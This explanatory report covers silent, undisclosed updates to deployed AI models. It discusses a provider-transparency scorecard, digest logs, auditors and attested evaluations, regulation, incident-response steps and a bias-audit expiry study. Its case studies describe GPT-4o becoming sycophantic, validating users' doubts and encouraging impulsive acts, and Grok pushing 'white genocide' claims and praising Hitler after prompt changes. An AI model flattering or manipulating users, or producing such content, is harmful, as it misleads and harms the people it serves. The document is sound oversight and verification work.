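The Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026, measures how far outsiders can connect a service with its evaluation. A silent update is a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour without the provider publicly disclosing it. One person scored nine companies that offer their own models over the internet on 29 questions, using only public documents, terms of service and ordinary developer access. The evidence file has more than 270 entries, each with a source, a date and a quoted passage. When no company met a criterion, the researchers searched again for counterexamples.

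| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| States which snapshot its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms | 3 of 9 |

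The average score was 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. Most of the providers therefore publish safety results that a customer can't connect to a particular version. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but doesn't specify which of the dated versions that developers request, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them.

Anthropic came closest, stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so not every number describes the model customers use. Customers also have to take Anthropic's word that the model's name refers to that snapshot.

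The scorecard's main weakness is that it relies on one rater. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies again, so it is unclear how often two raters would have agreed. Even the zero for confirming the served model depends partly on interpretation. The main analysis requires proof that the served and evaluated models are identical, while the scoring guide requires only that outsiders can connect the two using public information. A second rater might have given Anthropic credit under the guide. On the stricter reading, a provider would need something like attestation or a proof of inference to score above zero, so the zero isn't very surprising. The scores also cover only public disclosure, and a company with a low score may keep excellent internal records.

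Hosts that run other developers' models add further gaps. Together AI discloses the numerical precision of each model, so Abraham and Bucknall reasonably conclude that the other six hosts in their sample could too. A host may also keep offering a model after its developer has retired it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but AWS's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. For those 143 days, Bedrock customers could no longer compare the model's answers with current ones from Anthropic's own service.

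### When the contract forbids testing

A customer who knows how to test a service may still not be allowed to do so. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict certain competitive uses in language that could plausibly cover it.

Counting all six is cautious, because a hospital that checks its own medical assistant looks much less like a competitor than a rival AI company does. But providers do enforce such clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under one, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. A company that is open about its product may still restrict testing. Cohere had the highest percentage score of the nine companies, and Together AI's terms also prohibit benchmarking.

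Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by researchers, auditors and public bodies. Testers might have to disclose their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude a private hospital that wants to test a service it pays for. For now, a customer's best option is probably to negotiate a contract that lets it test the service and show the results to a regulator.

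### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Whom outsiders must trust | What stays secret | Dishonest act it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider checks itself | The provider | Everything | Tampering by a supplier or employee, but not by the provider itself |
| The provider publishes digests in an append-only log | The provider, to log every change and use the logged files; independent observers, to watch the log | The weights, and the prompts if the provider hides them properly | Altering or backdating the record |
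| An outside auditor holds the digests or a copy | The auditor, including its security if it holds a copy | The weights, except from an auditor with a copy | Altering the record or the archived model; with a copy or access to the servers, often also serving another model |
| The evaluation runs on attested hardware | The chip maker, the data centre's physical security and whoever reviewed the test program | The weights and the test questions | Reporting another model's results or editing the score |

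A provider can check its own model with little effort, and it can examine things that outsiders can't, such as routing and the contents of memory. These self-checks are good at finding accidental changes, especially if a separate team keeps the record where the deployment engineers can't edit it. But they give little assurance to a customer who suspects the provider.

The operator of an append-only log arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root. Anyone can check that a particular entry is in the tree, which takes about 20 digests for a log with a million entries. They can also check that each new tree contains the old one, so the operator can't quietly remove or change an entry. However, the operator could show one log to a regulator and another to customers. To detect this, independent observers need to compare the roots they receive, much as libraries compare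 their journals. Unlike model weights, the roots are tiny and public, so any number of people can hold them.

A published digest of 140 GB of weights gives a competitor no practical help in reconstructing them. A digest of a short system prompt is riskier, because a competitor can guess the text, compute its digest and see whether it matches. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before computing the digest, and giving that number only to an auditor.

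The log can't reveal a change the provider never entered, but outsiders can compare it with their tests. If a customer's tests show a clear change on 3 May and the log has no entry around that date, the provider has to explain the difference.

An outside auditor can hold just the digests while the developer archives the evaluated files. In a dispute, the auditor asks for the files and checks them against the digests, which reveals whether the developer has replaced or deleted any. An auditor with a full copy could also run tests that need the model's weights, such as the rank-based uniformity test and API-TAIL, on a closed model, but would have to protect the weights as securely as the developer does. The auditor also has a conflict of interest if the provider pays it and can dismiss it, so a customer should find out who controls the appointment.

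Attestation can cover the evaluation as well as the live service. The hardware loads the model and the test program into a protected area and signs a statement containing their digests and the score. The developer doesn't have to see the test questions, and the evaluator doesn't have to see the weights. If the live service later provides a valid attestation with the same weights digest, a customer can connect the score to the running model, although the filters and system prompt may still differ.

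A developer could still repeat an attested evaluation until the model passed. Suppose Heron 2 had to refuse at least 295 of 300 dangerous requests to pass, and its true refusal rate were 97%. It would pass a single run about 11% of the time, but with fresh questions for each run, it would pass at least one run in ten about 70% of the time. To prevent this, the evaluator can accept only runs that the developer logged before starting them, so that the evaluator can see if a result is missing.

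Sharif's draft standard, which expired in October 2026, would extend the record to individual answers. The provider would sign each answer together with the digest of the weights, the time and a digest of the user's request, so it could not later deny having produced the answer. But a provider could run a cheaper model and sign its answers with the evaluated model's digest, unless attested hardware controlled the signing key. The provider also holds the root key for the whole system, and anyone who stole it could forge the chain of records.

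For most services, the best arrangement available now is probably a public log combined with an outside auditor who holds the digests and can inspect the servers. Neither requires the developer to give away its weights. Attested evaluations would provide stronger evidence, but they require suitable hardware for both the test and the live service.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and its Code of Practice adds measures on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall object that such rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning and doesn't cover many changes to the surrounding system, such as a new filter.

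The Code's documentation form, as published in July 2025, comes closest to calling for a digest in its entry for evidence of a model's authenticity. The entry gives a secure hash as the example for models distributed as files, and a web address for models offered as a service. The same address can lead to a different version the next day.

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model (one of the most capable models) or a substantially modified version. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law doesn't require them to publish a digest connecting those assessments to the running service.

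The US federal commitments are voluntary. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

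The companies have also promised standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes these as minimum internal standards for the companies' own controls, so they may give the auditors little guidance. As these reports describe them, neither the four layers nor the deadlines require anyone to identify the version an auditor examined. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls without recording a digest, unless the contract requires one.

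### Why providers change quickly and disclose little

Providers have good reasons to change their systems quickly and to keep some details private. If users discover a way around a safety filter, the provider may need to fix it the same day, because waiting for a full evaluation would leave the weakness open. Publishing the filter's exact settings could help people evade it. System prompts and routing rules can also reveal how a product works and what it costs to run.

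Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist stricter disclosure rules because of compliance costs, greater exposure to audits and lost flexibility, though providers haven't stated these objections themselves. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes, but they don't claim that AI carries the same risks.

Most of these reasons apply to publishing details or repeating an evaluation, and much less to recording that a change happened. Northgate's evaluation of Heron 2 took five days, but adding a digest to a log takes seconds. The provider could log an urgent fix immediately, with a random number to hide its contents, and publish a description once the weakness was no longer useful to attackers. Competitors would still see how often the system changes. A provider that objects to this could send the entries to an outside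 auditor instead of a public log, though customers would then have to trust the auditor to report any missing entries.

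## What to do when a comparison fails

A storage system can repair most failures automatically. Decay is never intended, so the recorded contents are correct, and the system rebuilds the damaged block from its other disks. But the reference record for an AI model describes the version that was evaluated, which may not be the version that should be running. If the provider has since fixed a dangerous flaw, automatically restoring the evaluated version would bring the flaw back. A person therefore has to find out what changed and then decide which version to keep.

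### The procedure

1. **Repeat the comparison**, if possible from another machine. If it now passes, the stored files are probably fine and the fault lies in the memory or processor that did the checking. That server still needs attention, because the same fault could be spoiling its answers.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the changed files, the system prompt and settings in use, the deployment logs and some recent answers before anyone restarts or overwrites anything.
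3. **Check the record.** Verify its signature, compare it with a copy that somebody else holds, and confirm that it describes the version that should be on this server.
4. **Find the affected copies and period.** Check every other server at once. The last successful comparison on each one gives the earliest time the change could have happened, and the logs may narrow this down.
5. **Withdraw or restore.** Take the affected servers out of service, then either reload the evaluated version or keep the new one out of use until somebody has tested it.
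6. **Compare again.** Check the files, then send some fixed prompts through the public address, since a restoration can go wrong in the same ways as a release.
7. **Decide which evaluation results still stand.**

An operator who fears harm can change the order of the steps and cut the server off from users right after the first one. This destroys no evidence, but restarting the server would clear its memory.

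Skipping the second step can make it impossible to determine later which version of a model caused a problem. In December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded changes. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which xAI deployed to fix the problem.

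A customer of a hosted model can't reload the old files at step 5. The remaining options are to switch to another version, if the provider still offers one, to restrict the service to low-risk tasks, or to stop using it.

### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | What changed | Where | What the logs contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental corruption | A few bytes or blocks, matching no known version | One server, or several that share equipment | Often nothing, sometimes disk or memory errors |
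| Operator error | A complete version, but the wrong one | A group of servers, after a release or restart | An ordinary release whose author intended something else |
| Authorised change without notice | A complete new version | Every server, or a growing share of them | An approval that nobody passed on to the holder of the record |
| Unauthorised change | Often a small edit with a clear purpose | Anywhere | No approval, a skipped review or missing entries |

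If the operator has kept the changed file, comparing its Merkle tree with the evaluated file's shows which blocks differ. For Heron 2, one changed block out of 34.2 million suggests an equipment fault, while changes in nearly every block suggest a different version. Changes confined to one or two tensors are more suspicious, because corruption rarely lines up with tensor boundaries.

These signs can mislead, because someone using a stolen account can leave an approval that looks ordinary. The investigator should therefore contact the person named in the approval, without using that account, and ask whether they gave it. If the change was unauthorised, everything else the account could edit is also suspect, including the record.

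### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o was an authorised change that the company did not announce in advance. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began introducing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become too eager to please, validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

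Interconnects (2025) notes that the update included new weights and a new system prompt. A daily comparison with a record from 23 April would therefore have failed on a growing number of servers from Thursday, and would have shown another change to the prompt on Sunday night. By about Tuesday, the weights would have matched again. OpenAI's staff would have learned nothing from the first failure, since they had made the change themselves. An automatic repair system would have helped by removing the new weights, but once OpenAI had accepted those weights into the record, the system would have undone Sunday's emergency change to the prompt.

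Outsiders would have gained more from a public log of digests, which would have given ChatGPT's users (500 million a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*) the date of the change. They would still have had to test the model to discover the flattery.

Even OpenAI's own tests had missed the model's sycophancy, which its release process did not specifically test for. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. An evaluator who responds to a mismatch by repeating the old tests could likewise miss a change that those tests don't measure.

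### Grok, February to July 2025

An unauthorised change need not be malicious, and the files alone can't show whether it was. In February 2025, the version of Grok that answers posts on X briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee's unapproved edit to Grok's instructions. In a post that Willison reproduces, Babuschkin said the employee had thought the change would help.

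The second case began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when somebody changed the prompt to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The bot then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said the change bypassed its code review, according to a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

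A digest of the weights would presumably have matched throughout, since xAI described only a change to the prompt. A digest of the prompt would have changed at 3:15, and a check every few minutes could have detected the change before most American users were awake. The lack of an approved review would then have shown that this was not a normal release.

The July incident would have been harder to catch. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to upstream code, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, unexpectedly brought back old instructions, including not to fear offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok produced antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Staff found the responsible lines by testing the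 bot with different instructions removed.

xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), so the weights would again have matched. The published prompt would probably have matched too. Willison found that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the history of the prompts xAI had put on GitHub, which the company updated by hand. A digest of the serving code would have changed, but with a planned update behind it.

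A digest of the complete text that reaches the model could have caught this. That text is different for every user, so the operator has to send a fixed test message, with the date and user details held constant, and compute the digest of everything the software adds to it. The old instructions would have changed the digest as soon as the update went live.

Even if the weights had matched, the problem could still have been in the model itself. Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a small change of prompt could alter the behavior of other companies' models so much. If Bicking was right, the evaluated model already had the weakness, and a test under the normal prompt had not exposed it.

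### When to evaluate again

Deciding how much of an evaluation to repeat is the hardest step. Repeating all of it after every change would make urgent fixes slow and expensive, while repeating none of it leaves users with results for a different system. Since the law doesn't clearly define a "material" change, Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own obligation:

- **Capability.** A change moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters how often the system refuses a fixed set of unsafe requests, or adds a dangerous capability. The provider has to carry out a full re-evaluation.
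- **Drift.** Answers to a large set of prompts shift past a calibrated threshold, for example in how reliably they follow a required format. The provider has to update its documentation.
- **Component.** The provider modifies a part such as the system prompt, a filter, retrieval, routing, access to tools, the computing budget for each answer or the tokenizer. The provider has to log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

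Three common changes show where the proposal works and where it has gaps.

| Change | Component trigger | Drift trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Always, even for a corrected typo | If enough answers shift | If scores or refusals change enough |
| Conversion to 4 bits | Not on the list | If somebody measures a large enough shift | If somebody measures a large enough change |
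| New safety filter | Always | If enough answers shift | Probably, if the filter works well |

The disclosure rule works well for an edited prompt because nobody has to judge whether the edit matters. The re-evaluation rule is weaker. Grok's May prompt would probably have set off the drift trigger, because the bot raised the same subject in unrelated conversations, but Grok's benchmark scores and refusals of unsafe requests might hardly have changed. The same could be true of GPT-4o's flattery. In both cases, the provider might have had to update its documentation but not re-evaluate the model.

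Abraham and Bucknall classify quantisation as a change to the model, but their list of components covers only the layers around the model. Converting a model to lower precision therefore sets off a trigger only if somebody measures the difference, even though Kadadekar's results show that refusals can collapse while quality scores hold steady. Adding numerical precision to the list would be a simple remedy.

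Rules for re-evaluation can also be too strict. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites Anthropic's redeployment of Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. The component trigger would have required a dated disclosure, which Anthropic gave. But a filter that blocks many more unsafe requests also "significantly changes" refusals, so the provider would have to repeat the full evaluation even though the change was an improvement. That could discourage providers from fixing loopholes quickly. It would be more sensible to let them install such a filter immediately and then test only what it affects.

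Abraham and Bucknall leave open where to set the thresholds. They also warn that a provider could tune its system to the fixed prompts while its other behaviour drifts. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting trusted outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

### Choosing the tests to repeat

For a single service, the evaluator can work out which parts of the system each result depends on. Heron 2's score on dangerous requests depends on the weights, the system prompt and the output filter, so it needs to be rechecked if any of these changes. The result of a test on the weights alone still holds if the prompt or filter changes. A new collection of clinical guidelines means rechecking the medical questions, but probably not most of the dangerous requests.

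The tests must cover the harm that a change is likely to cause. After the operator installs a stricter filter, Northgate should repeat the 300 dangerous requests and add harmless questions about doses, which the filter may now block by mistake. If the weights have changed, Northgate should repeat every test. Someone should also read new conversations, because the GPT-4o update passed all the tests OpenAI already had.

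A small sample can help decide whether to investigate further, but a clean result is a poor reason to stop, because a small sample can easily miss a rare fault.

### An audit that expired

Facchini studied how long an evaluation stays accurate when a provider controls the model. The question matters legally because New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and employers can rely on each result for up to a year.

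Facchini asked models to decide whether an imaginary investment fund should invest in a startup, and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each model judged 216 founder profiles 25 times each, which took 5,400 calls per model for each pitch. Four models took part on 14 September 2025, six on 14 September 2026, and six again five weeks later, when they also judged five other pitches. The total was 248,400 calls.

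Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. It favoured graduates of elite universities by an average of €16,950 in 2025 and €12,966 in 2026. Its preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so the change didn't come from Facchini's side. A joint test of nine such effects gave a p-value of 0.005, and the premium for elite graduates hardly changed over the following five weeks.

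The evidence for any particular effect is weaker. When Facchini used the stricter method of treating each founder's name as one observation, no single change was statistically significant after correction for the nine comparisons. The 2025 responses also didn't include the name of the model that had answered, so the cause could be new weights, new serving software or something else.

The other three models are stronger evidence of expiry. Their providers had retired two, and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used. Even a careful audit of a retired model can't describe what customers are using now.

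The successor models shared the general preference for elite graduates, which appeared in all 16 runs on the main pitch, but its size and form changed. DeepSeek's older model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often and gave those it funded €30,435 more. With its successor, the gap in funding rate grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts shrank to €9,403. An auditor who compared only the amounts again would have reported an improvement.

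Customers can't count on much warning. OpenAI and Mistral both state a six-month notice period for generally available models, but each gave only three months for its model in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

Facchini recommends four routines for organisations that use such models:

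1. Use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request.
2. Treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint as a reason for a new audit, and not just as a matter for the IT department.
3. Audit the decision as well as the amount, because a bias can move from one to the other.
4. Keep the prompt, its version and the scoring rules, so that a change in the test doesn't look like a change in the model.

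The fourth takes the least work, and Facchini's study depended on it, since without the saved prompts nobody could have ruled out a change in the wording. The second works well for retirements and redirects, which are rare and have dates. Fingerprints raise different issues, which the last part of this section explains.

### An incident from alert to closure

Suppose Heron 2's operator is trying out a 4-bit version that would be cheaper to run. On Tuesday 10 November 2026, a script meant for test machines installs it on 40 of the 200 live servers. Each server checks the files against the 4-bit version's own record as it loads them, so they pass. The daily scheduled checks use Northgate's record instead and run on a different server about every seven minutes.

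| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The 40 servers start answering users with the 4-bit version |
| 02:46 | The scheduled check on one of them fails and alerts the engineer on duty |
| 02:50 | A second reading, from another machine, gives the same wrong digests |
| 02:58 | The engineer has saved the files, settings and logs |
| 03:05 | The record's signature is valid, and the record matches Northgate's copy |
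| 03:10 | A check of all the servers finds 40 with the same wrong files |
| 03:12 | The engineer takes all 40 out of service |
| 04:30 | After reloading and passing new checks, 39 return to service; one stays isolated for testing |

Together the 40 servers answer about 1,390 requests a minute, so users received about 86,000 answers from the 4-bit version in 62 minutes, about 36,000 of them after the alert. The 62-minute figure comes from the deployment log. Without the log, about a million answers would have been suspect, because the average server had last passed its check 12 hours earlier. Three of the 40 servers had passed a check in the two hours before 02:10, which is consistent with the log.

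The cause is operator error. The files are a complete, known version, they appeared on a group of servers at the same moment, and the script's author confirms the mistake.

The October results still apply to the restored servers because the files and settings match the record and the fixed prompts give normal answers. Northgate does not repeat any tests on them, but it runs all 1,200 medical questions and 300 dangerous requests on the isolated server to find out what the 86,000 answers were like.

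The 4-bit version gets 51 medical questions wrong, compared with 48 in October. It fails 13 that the original got right and gets 10 right that the original failed, which could easily be chance. But it refuses 279 dangerous requests, down from 291, because it answers 14 that the original refused and refuses 2 that the original answered. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

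Because of this result, staff search the 86,000 conversations for dangerous requests, find 110 and send them to the restored model. It refuses five that the 4-bit version had answered. The operator reports these five to Northgate and to the hospitals concerned, and changes the loading check so that live servers accept only files listed in the evaluation's record. The 4-bit version stays out of service until somebody has improved its refusals and Northgate has made a record for it. The operator closes the incident on Thursday.

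### Too many alerts

Most mismatches will be harmless, and staff who have closed fifty harmless alerts may close the next one without looking. Ignored alerts are arguably worse than no alerts, because managers will assume that somebody is monitoring the model.

OpenAI's system_fingerprint codes kept changing throughout Ristea and Mavroudis's survey. When codes change this often, anyone who strictly followed Facchini's second routine would be ordering new audits almost continuously.

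One remedy is to have an alarm from an inexpensive check trigger a closer test instead of alerting a person. Chauvin and colleagues propose using their hourly monitoring this way. But their strict threshold can leave small changes unreported, so it is better suited to surveying many services than to a hospital monitoring one.

An operator with access to the files can avoid expected mismatches by having whoever approves a release sign a new record before it goes out. The comparison then fails only if the deployed files differ from the approved ones. This works only if the deployment script cannot sign records, since it could otherwise produce a valid record for the wrong files. If 40 servers have the same wrong digest, the operator can also combine their alerts into one.

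The urgency of the response can depend on what has changed. New weights, a new prompt or a loosened filter should trigger an immediate alert, even at night, while a routine software update can go on a list that an engineer reads each morning. Routine updates still need that review because one of Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 came with a change to the serving code. The operator can test whether staff still respond by occasionally putting a wrong file on a server that receives no traffic and timing how long anyone takes to investigate.
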